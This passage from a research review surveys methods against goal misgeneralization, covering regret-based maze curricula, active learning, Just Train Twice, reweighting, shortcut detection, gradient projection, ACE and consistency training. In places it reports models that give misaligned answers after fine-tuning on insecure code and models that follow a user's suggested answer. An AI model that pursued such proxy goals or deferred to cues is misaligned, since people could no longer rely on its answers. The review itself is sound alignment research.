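Among the three versions that depend on the training mixture, the identity version generally did best and the constant version worst, with the binomial version in between. This is the order in which they preserve proxy-breaking mazes. It is good evidence that copying these mazes is what helps, since the versions differ only in their edits. (Two combinations are missing. The researchers didn't run the constant version with exact regret in Cheese on a Dish, or with estimated regret in Keys and Chests.)

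The binomial version also failed in Keys and Chests when it used estimated regret. Its edits sometimes created proxy-breaking mazes, but an algorithm that underestimates the regret on such mazes will tend to drop these new ones too.

Only the unrestricted version could prevent the wrong goal when the training mixture contained no proxy-breaking mazes (α = 0), because it still filled its buffer with such mazes under either measure of regret. The other three started with ambiguous mazes, and their edits produced only more ambiguous mazes, so no way of measuring regret could help.

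This success is less impressive if the edits can move the cheese, because a designer who can write such an edit could have placed the cheese at random from the beginning. That would mean training at a share of 100%, where domain randomization already works in both cheese tasks. The researchers treat the unrestricted version as a baseline and expected it to do about as well as training at 100%.

On the other hand, the designer doesn't need to know that the mouse prefers the corner. The designer only needs to list what can vary in a maze (the walls, the starting point and the cheese position) and allow edits to change all three. In an environment with hundreds of adjustable features, random sampling might rarely produce a situation that exposes a given proxy. A curriculum could then help find the few variations on which the agent does badly.

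I find this reply harder to apply to Keys and Chests, where the unrestricted edit is a choice between the two kinds of maze that the researchers designed to separate the goals. Adding or removing one key or chest at a time would have been a fairer test. In all three tasks, the researchers also knew the proxy before they began. The experiments therefore don't show how well a curriculum would work if its designer had listed the possible variations without a particular proxy in mind.

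Another option is to learn the range of possible levels from data. *Imagined Autocurricula* trains a world model on recorded experience. The world model generates simulated environments, and a curriculum chooses which of them to use for training. Agents trained entirely inside the world model transferred well to new environments, but the method was designed to improve transfer, not to correct wrong goals. If the recordings only showed cheese in the corner, the model might not generate cheese anywhere else.

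### Good averages with blind spots

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested mice on 122 cheese positions in one maze. Mice trained with more advanced curricula generally failed at fewer positions, but some methods still had what the researchers call "blind spots".

Suppose a mouse fails at 6 of the 122 positions and scores 0.98 at each of the others. Its average score is 0.93, only 0.05 below the best possible, so by that measure it has nearly learned the intended goal. But its regret at each of the six positions is still 0.98, so its worst case, which minimax regret training tries to improve, is no better than the original corner-seeker's.

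The main results are averages over randomly generated proxy-breaking mazes, so such a weakness could easily go unnoticed. About 7% of those mazes are unsolvable, which lowers the average by more than the six blind spots would. The experiments show that curricula make failures much rarer, but they don't show that current algorithms achieve the theorem's guarantee.

Estimated regret might help explain some blind spots, because it is 0 in any maze where the mouse has never found the cheese. At very small shares, the mouse may also have trained with too few cheese positions. Neither explanation has direct experimental support, and the heat maps show only one wall layout, one starting point and one training run per setting.

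### Is the extra computing time worthwhile?

A curriculum run took about 80 minutes in either cheese task, compared with 40 for domain randomization. In Keys and Chests, a curriculum run took about 110 minutes and a domain randomization run about 60.

The extra time goes into playing mazes to estimate regret. For every batch of mazes that the mouse trains on, both algorithms play an average of two more batches without updating its network, so a run with 200 million training steps includes about 600 million steps of play. The run takes only twice as long because the extra steps don't require training updates. In a slower simulator, or with a language model that takes several minutes to attempt each task, training could take closer to three times as long.

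Domain randomization could use the additional time for more training. The runs of 1,500 million steps in Cheese on a Dish would take about five hours at the same speed. At shares below 0.1%, the mice in those runs still did worse than mice trained for 80 minutes with most of the curricula. More computing time alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage of curricula in this task.

If the designer can easily generate proxy-breaking mazes, raising their share to 10% and using domain randomization is simpler than using a curriculum. The curriculum becomes worthwhile when such mazes are rare and the designer can't pick them out.

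### Beyond small mazes

All these results come from one team, which used 13 × 13 mazes with a correct reward. No published experiment appears to have tested a regret-based curriculum against goal misgeneralization in a much richer environment or with a language-model agent. In 2026, Brown and Young continued studying how agents generalize their goals, but they used even smaller mazes and did not use a curriculum to choose the levels.

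Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that the method should improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary would be better at finding or creating situations where the agent fails. This is plausible if the adversary is a capable model, but the algorithms in their experiments mainly sort mazes by estimated regret, so their performance is limited by how accurate those estimates are. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* reports that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that this problem gets worse in larger environments.

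The mouse also has the advantage of seeing the whole maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended their theorem to agents that see only part of a level, but the guarantee becomes weaker. The possible shortfall after deployment grows from ε to

ε + (lowest achievable worst-case regret − lowest achievable regret on deployment levels).

In Beukman and colleagues' example with two identical-looking T-mazes, no policy can reduce the worst-case regret below 1. If the agent encounters only ordinary mazes after deployment, where it could achieve a regret of 0, the added term is 1. No ordinary maze is worth more than 0.9, so the agent could then fail in all of them without violating the guarantee. This weaker guarantee may be the relevant one for an agent that browses the web, because it rarely sees everything that affects its task.

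Similar curricula are now in use for language models, though for a different purpose. *Frontier Learning* (2026) selects among generators of reasoning problems. The model attempts each problem several times, and the regret is

1 − success rate, if at least one attempt succeeds; 0 otherwise.

A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts has an estimated regret of 0.875. A problem that it never solves has an estimated regret of 0, because the method treats it as too difficult to learn from. So a proxy-breaking problem that the model always fails gets low priority, as in *Avalon-M1*, even if the model has the skill to solve it.

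Averaging makes rare proxy-breaking problems even harder to find. *Frontier Learning* ranks generators by the average regret of their problems, so that a few outliers don't determine a generator's priority. If 1% of a generator's problems have a regret of 0.875 and the model has mastered the rest, the average is less than 0.009. A generator whose problems the model solves half the time has an average of 0.5 and gets much higher priority. This makes sense for teaching mathematics efficiently, but a designer looking for a wrong goal would want to find the outliers.

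*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of how such models can generate their own training, says regret serves the same purpose for environments as learnability does for tasks. It covers agents that train in programs written by models, in simulated worlds and in live applications. Some of these environments could offer a much wider range of situations than a maze generator, but their rewards may be less reliable. In one system, a model invents tasks for an agent that uses a graphical interface, then estimates the agent's reward from screenshots. If that estimate is wrong on unusual screens, a curriculum could repeatedly train the agent on those errors.

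*COvolve* (2026) uses language models to generate environments and policies that compete in a game. It maximizes the score in the worst environment rather than minimizing regret. This objective permits the wrong goal when the worst environment is unsolvable, so such a system would need a way to exclude unsolvable environments before it could be expected to correct a proxy.

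## What can be done with a fixed dataset or without a reliable reward?

A regret-based curriculum needs a generator that can produce proxy-breaking levels and a reward that scores them correctly. Someone training a bird classifier on an existing collection of photographs can't generate new examples, and an agent already working in unfamiliar surroundings may have no reward there. The methods below replace the missing part with substitutes such as a person's labels, a first model's mistakes or a sentence describing the right rule.

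### Which photographs are worth labelling?

Suppose a designer has thousands of unlabelled photographs but can label only a few hundred. If 5% of the photographs break the proxy, a random sample of 100 will include about five that do. Active learning uses the model to select which photographs to label. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this method would select the photographs that separate the intended rule from the proxy.

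The researchers used uncertainty sampling. They fine-tuned a model on a small labelled set, ran it on the unlabelled pool and picked the examples where its most probable label had the lowest probability. They added these examples, with their labels, to the training set, fine-tuned the original model again on the larger set, and repeated the process.

In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. When the model chose which pictures to have labeled, it picked mismatched ones far more often than chance. With the same number of labels, it was 11 percentage points more accurate on a balanced test than a model trained on randomly chosen pictures, and about 25 points more accurate on the mismatched ones. It needed only a fifth as many labels to match the other model's final accuracy. The difference was smaller on other tasks, where random choice needed 1.8 times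 as many labels for wildlife camera photographs, 1.6 times for detecting people in scenes with trees or buildings, and 1.3 times for predicting the star ratings of product reviews.

All these models were pretrained on large collections of images or text. When Tamkin and colleagues started image networks from random weights, uncertainty sampling gave no benefit or made the results worse. The amount of pretraining also seemed to matter. On the wildlife photographs, uncertainty sampling didn't help a network pretrained on a smaller image collection, but it did help two networks pretrained on a larger one.

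The proposed reason is that pretraining separates the relevant features. Tamkin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify both the bird and the background from the networks' internal activity, and the classifiers worked much better on the pretrained networks.

Suppose the bird and the background each shift the log-odds of the label by 2. When they agree, the total is 4 and the model is 98% confident. When they disagree, the total is 0 and the model is 50% confident, so uncertainty sampling picks that picture. Now suppose the model has learned only the background, which shifts the log-odds by 4. The model is then 98% confident on every picture, so uncertainty sampling can't find the ones it gets wrong. The method therefore works best on a model that has learned both features and doesn't yet rely on only one, and it would be poorly suited to a mouse that runs confidently to the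 corner.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Often the labels already exist, but nobody knows which examples break the proxy. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used a model's errors to find them. They trained a model briefly, so that it learned the easy proxy and got many of the exceptions wrong. They collected the training examples it misclassified, called the error set, and trained a second model on data in which each of these examples appeared many times.

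The table shows each method's accuracy in the group where it did worst. The last column is for a method that is given the group of every training example.

| Dataset | Proxy | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Groups known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity hair colour | gender | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | negative words | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
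| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | mentions of identity groups | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, training twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and the method that knows the groups.

Liu and colleagues also report how much more common each group is in the Waterbirds error set than in the training data. Multiplying these figures by the groups' sizes gives the approximate contents of the error set.

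| Picture | Share of training data | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 73% | 1% |

About 46% of the error set breaks the proxy, compared with 5% of the training data. The error set contains about 5.5% of all the pictures. Training the second model on each picture in the error set 50 times would raise the share of proxy-breaking examples in its training from 5% to about 35%, without adding new pictures.

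More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which don't break the proxy. When Liu and colleagues removed them, accuracy in the worst group still fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, perhaps because waterbirds of any kind are in the minority. Replacing each picture in the error set with another from the same group made almost no difference, so the mixture of groups matters more than the particular pictures.

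The length of the first stage is critical. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse outside that range. A large network that trains for too long memorizes the exceptions, which leaves the error set empty. Updating the error set every 10 passes during the second stage, rather than every 50, lowered accuracy in the worst group from 88.6% to 77.1%. Maze curricula, by contrast, update their choices constantly. The difference may be that a model trained on a fixed dataset can memorize the rare examples, which then drop out of the error set before the model has learned the general rule.

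To choose the length of the first stage, a designer needs some pictures with both the bird and the background labelled. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, accuracy in the worst group fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on the celebrity photographs. For Waterbirds, 119 labelled pictures were enough, though half as many gave noticeably worse results. Somebody therefore still has to know what the proxy is, even though nobody has to find the proxy-breaking examples in the training data.

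Fazla and Hashemi do without even this small set. They train one model to exaggerate the proxy, by giving extra weight to the pictures that are already easy for it, and a second model to learn what the first one missed. They then give each picture two difficulty scores, one for the proxy and one for the intended feature. They keep 10% of the dataset, starting with pictures on which the proxy fails and adding a selection of the others.

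An ordinary network trained on this tenth of the data reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On a set of coloured digits in which only 0.5% of examples break the proxy, it reached 83.4%, compared with 56.6% for ordinary training on everything and 1.8% for training on a random tenth. Proxy-breaking digits would make up at most 5% of the selection even if the algorithm kept all of them. The selection can't contain more of these examples than the full dataset, so the improvement over training on everything must come from leaving out the right ambiguous examples.

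### Rare examples or wrong labels?

A model that relies on the background classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. It does the same with a landbird on land that somebody has mistakenly labelled "waterbird". Both predictions disagree with the label, so the model's errors alone don't distinguish waterbirds on land from mislabelled landbirds.

Suppose 5% of pictures break the proxy, a random 10% of all labels are wrong, and the first model follows the background perfectly. It misclassifies the correctly labelled proxy-breaking pictures, which make up 4.5% of the data, and the mislabelled ambiguous ones, which make up 9.5%. About two-thirds of the error set is therefore mislabelled. The intended rule also disagrees with the labels on these mislabelled pictures, so showing them to the second model 50 times would train it against that rule.

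Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that label errors do more harm when they are concentrated in the rare groups. This makes sense, because a waterbird on land that is labelled "landbird" supports the background rule. Even a method designed to correct labels before retraining, by comparing each example with its neighbours, did substantially worse in this situation.

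Jo and colleagues replace the model's errors with a measure of distance. They take a small, correctly labelled set in which the groups are known and build from it a reference collection that consists mainly of the rare groups. For each class, they calculate the cheapest way to move the training examples onto the reference examples, where moving between dissimilar pictures costs more. The calculation gives each training example a price *f*, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example counted for more. Its weight in training is then proportional to

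exp(−*f* ÷ τ),

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A mislabelled landbird looks unlike the reference waterbirds, so it gets a high price and a low weight. Jo and colleagues report much better results than earlier methods with both random and concentrated label errors.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a small set of examples with known groups to decide how to weight the other training examples. With up to 40% of the labels on those other examples flipped, accuracy in the worst group fell only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples ended up with weights close to 0. Both methods depend on the small set being correctly labelled, so a designer who can check only some of the labels should start with that set.

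### Can software find the shortcut?

Every method that uses a group-labelled set requires somebody to think of the proxy first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negative word". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The software then runs the code on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate portions of the data.

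A classifier may not use every pattern in the data. To test whether it uses a particular one, another language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the software measures whether the classifier's answer changes. In a check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

The researchers tried this on classifiers that judge whether one sentence implies another. Of the ten patterns the software selected, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a label by about ten, yet neither model used it. In film reviews, the software correctly didn't flag any words of approval as shortcuts. Those words predict a positive label, but they are part of what the classifier is supposed to judge.

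Since each pattern is a piece of code, it can also divide the training data into groups without human labels. On toxic comments, retraining the last layer of BERT on balanced groups raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that other researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. On sentence pairs, BERT's best score on a test designed to catch reliance on shared words rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%, but guessing would give about 50%.

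Ravuru and Srivastava left Just Train Twice out of their toxic-comment comparison because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the training examples, which they considered too few for the second stage. Liu and colleagues got the method to work on the same dataset, so how useful a first model's errors are can depend on how that model was trained.

The software can find only patterns that a line of code can detect in a text, which excludes tone and many matters of style. It also can't add examples that contradict a shortcut. If every training text with a negative word had the same label, there would be no such examples to give more weight.

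### Blocking one direction of learning

When all the examples carry the unwanted feature, a designer can try to restrict what the model learns from them. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose doing this in two rounds.

They first fine-tune a language model normally and examine how its weights changed. Their assumption is that an unwanted trait, such as a malicious persona, pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, while a complex task pushes them in many directions. The largest single component of the change should then belong to the trait. At each place where fine-tuning adds weights, they describe this component by two vectors, *u* and *v*. They discard the fine-tuned weights and start again, this time removing that component from every gradient *g*:

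*g* ← *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ *uv*ᵀ.

The model keeps whatever it already knew about the trait but can't easily learn to rely on it more.

They also prove a bound on the error. Suppose the trait's average gradient is five times as large as the task's, and the task spreads evenly over 100 directions. Ignoring sampling noise, the match between the true direction and the estimated one, where 1 is perfect, is at least

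1 − 2 × (1/5) ÷ √100 = 0.96.

If the task involved only one direction, the bound would be 0.6.

A model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to write insecure code, gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of unrelated questions, not counting incoherent answers. With the second round of training, that rate fell to 0%, and the model still wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% before. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 0.5%.

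The third experiment used financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the texts politically right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other subjects from 0.336 to 0.473, while with the new method it rose only to 0.397. The financial content of the model's answers scored 0.99 out of 5 with the new method, which was better than the 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning but much worse than the 1.69 before any fine-tuning.

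Choosing between two simple rules is harder for this method. In the corner maze, "go to the cheese" may change the weights as coherently as "go to the corner", and the calculation doesn't identify which one the designer wants. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that a practitioner can inspect the direction before deciding to remove it, but this again requires someone to recognize the proxy.

### Two possible goals and one bit of feedback

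An agent may encounter many proxy-breaking levels after training but receive no reward in them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *CoinRun*. Their agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It recorded what it saw in the first 50 steps but was not told which situations would earn a reward.

The ACE algorithm compares images from the new levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It searches for reward functions that explain the training rewards equally well but differ on the new levels. It found two, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

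The agent can then pursue the average of the two functions, which the researchers call being prudent. Alternatively, it can get one bit of information from a person by showing them two images, one that scores highly under each function, and asking which is correct. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with random coins, using the chosen function in place of a real reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
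|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent: pursues both possible goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that a person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent's successes were mostly luck, as in the earlier tests with an invisible coin. Its small lead over the random mover could come from avoiding monsters and lava. The agent with human feedback beat the random mover by 16.2 points. It sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

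The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't compare it with an agent trained on randomly placed coins using the true reward, so it isn't clear how many of these failures come from the wrong goal rather than from the difficulty of the levels. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard for other researchers to check or extend.

One bit was enough because there were only two candidate goals and one was right. If the algorithm had proposed "reach the right-hand end" and "reach the highest platform", the person's answer could not have identified the right goal. CoinRun has few plausible goals, but a more complex environment could require many more questions.

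### Can the designer simply state the rule?

Unlike the mouse, a language model understands language, so a designer can tell it the intended goal. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sentence can replace proxy-breaking examples.

Their cleanest test has no such examples. Each of the 200 training problems gives two numbers and an answer, which is always 2 more than the first number and 2 less than the second. The numbers 17 and 5 don't fit this pattern, since adding 2 to the first gives 19 and subtracting 2 from the second gives 3. The designer supplies a sentence that says which number matters, but not what to do with it.

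Putting that sentence in every training prompt barely helped once the researchers removed it for the test. The labels still fitted both rules, so the model had little reason to connect the sentence with the calculation. Gao and colleagues therefore use the sentence to change the training objective. They also write a misleading sentence, which recommends the other number, and minimize

*L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋).

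Here *L*₀ is the usual error on the correct answer, *L*₊ is the error when the prompt includes the right sentence, and *L*₋ is the error when it includes the misleading one. Because of the minus sign, training discourages the model from reaching the correct answer when the prompt recommends the wrong number. This penalty is small because γ is 0.1.

| Training method | Correct when the first number matters | Correct when the second number matters |
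|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Right sentence in each prompt | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| Both sentences in one instruction | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| New objective | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The first row shows the model's inductive bias, which favoured the first number about two to one. With the new objective, a short description overcame that bias in either direction. Leaving out either of the added terms lowered accuracy, in one case to 27%. Gao and colleagues don't fully explain why the effect continues when the sentences are gone.

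The results are much weaker on a more realistic task, in which the model read a description of a patient and chose between five diagnoses. Some descriptions began with a suggested diagnosis. In training, the suggestion was right 70% of the time, and the other 30% of these examples broke the rule "follow the suggestion". Even with this many proxy-breaking examples, the model's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning fell from 65.8% without a suggestion to 37.0% with a misleading one. With the new objective, which adds a warning in words, accuracy still fell by 23 points, from 68.2% to 45.2%.

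The wording also affects the results. On toxic comments, five pairs of sentences gave average scores between 0.820 and 0.864 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.761 for ordinary fine-tuning. One of the weaker pairs focused on stereotypes and included an instruction to treat everything else as harmless, which replaced one wrong rule with another. A designer also has to know which proxy the model is likely to learn in order to write the misleading sentence.

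### Would the agent know when to ask?

A designer who can't predict the proxy might hope the agent will notice when something is unusual and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. One agent trained on ordinary levels, while a second agent, the mentor, trained on levels with randomly placed coins. In 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the first agent could ask the mentor to choose its next action.

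In the first experiments, the agent asked when it was uncertain, for example when no action had a high probability. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, and all of them helped the agent get more coins. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, because a misplaced coin didn't make it less certain about going right.

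Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate detector to recognize unusual situations from either the screen image or the activity inside the agent's network. The version that used network activity did better, though no better than an agent that asked for help at random, whose requests at least came early enough for the mentor to act.

To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained a policy on the test levels to decide when to ask. This isn't practical, because a designer who had those levels and their rewards could train the agent on them directly. The version given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The version given only the agent's internal activity asked 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where there are often coins.

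The agent's network apparently contained little or no information about the coin, which fits the earlier finding that the CoinRun critic's estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible. A rule for when to ask can't respond to something the agent doesn't represent, so a detector that looks for misplaced targets should have its own view of the environment. This may be less of a problem for language models, since many can still detect the intended feature while following the proxy.

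Asking the mentor for help also leaves the agent's goal unchanged, because in these experiments the advice affected only the next action and the agent's network never learned from it. A designer could save the situations in which the mentor and the agent disagreed and use them as labelled proxy-breaking examples for further training. Somebody would have to pay for the mentor's time, a cost that Trinh and colleagues didn't include.

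### Learning to ignore a cue

A more direct approach is to train the model not to react to the proxy. Language models often change their answer when a user writes something like "I believe the answer is B". In consistency training, a model learns to give the same answer with and without such a cue. This doesn't require known correct answers, because the training target is the model's own answer without the cue.

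*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of this method on two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. One version trains on the model's written answers, two on its internal activity, and one uses rewards. The training data contained 1,213 multiple-choice questions, and the cue was wrong in about 80% of them.

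All four versions made the models follow both wrong and correct cues less, by about the same amount. The researchers tested this by adding either a correct or a wrong cue to questions that the model got wrong without a cue. When the cue came before the answer options, the drops in influence for correct and wrong cues differed by at most 7 percentage points.

Much of the effect also depended on the cue coming before the question, as it always did in training. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the two versions that train on internal activity removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. The models also still used the components that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Resetting a few of these components to their state without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors.

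Correct cues lose their influence because a model can satisfy the objective perfectly by ignoring every cue. On 144 of the 239 training questions with a correct cue, the target was also wrong, because it was the smaller model's own answer and that answer disagreed with the cue. Consistency training removes the reason to follow the cue but gives the model no better rule in its place. Similarly, training the mouse to behave the same way wherever the corner is would not teach it to seek cheese.

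Adding correct answers to the targets didn't solve the problem. In one variant, Gupta and colleagues corrected the model's answer when the model was wrong and the cue was right, and dropped questions where both were wrong. In the smaller model, correct cues still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones, and the overall effect was weaker. This may be partly because a bare "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence. A mouse can see where the cheese is, but a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for judging such a cue.

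Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising experiment by another team, which used reinforcement learning to train models with cues that were right half the time. Half of the training questions therefore broke the rule "follow the cue", and the team reliably rewarded correct answers on all of the questions. The models kept their performance when the cue was right.
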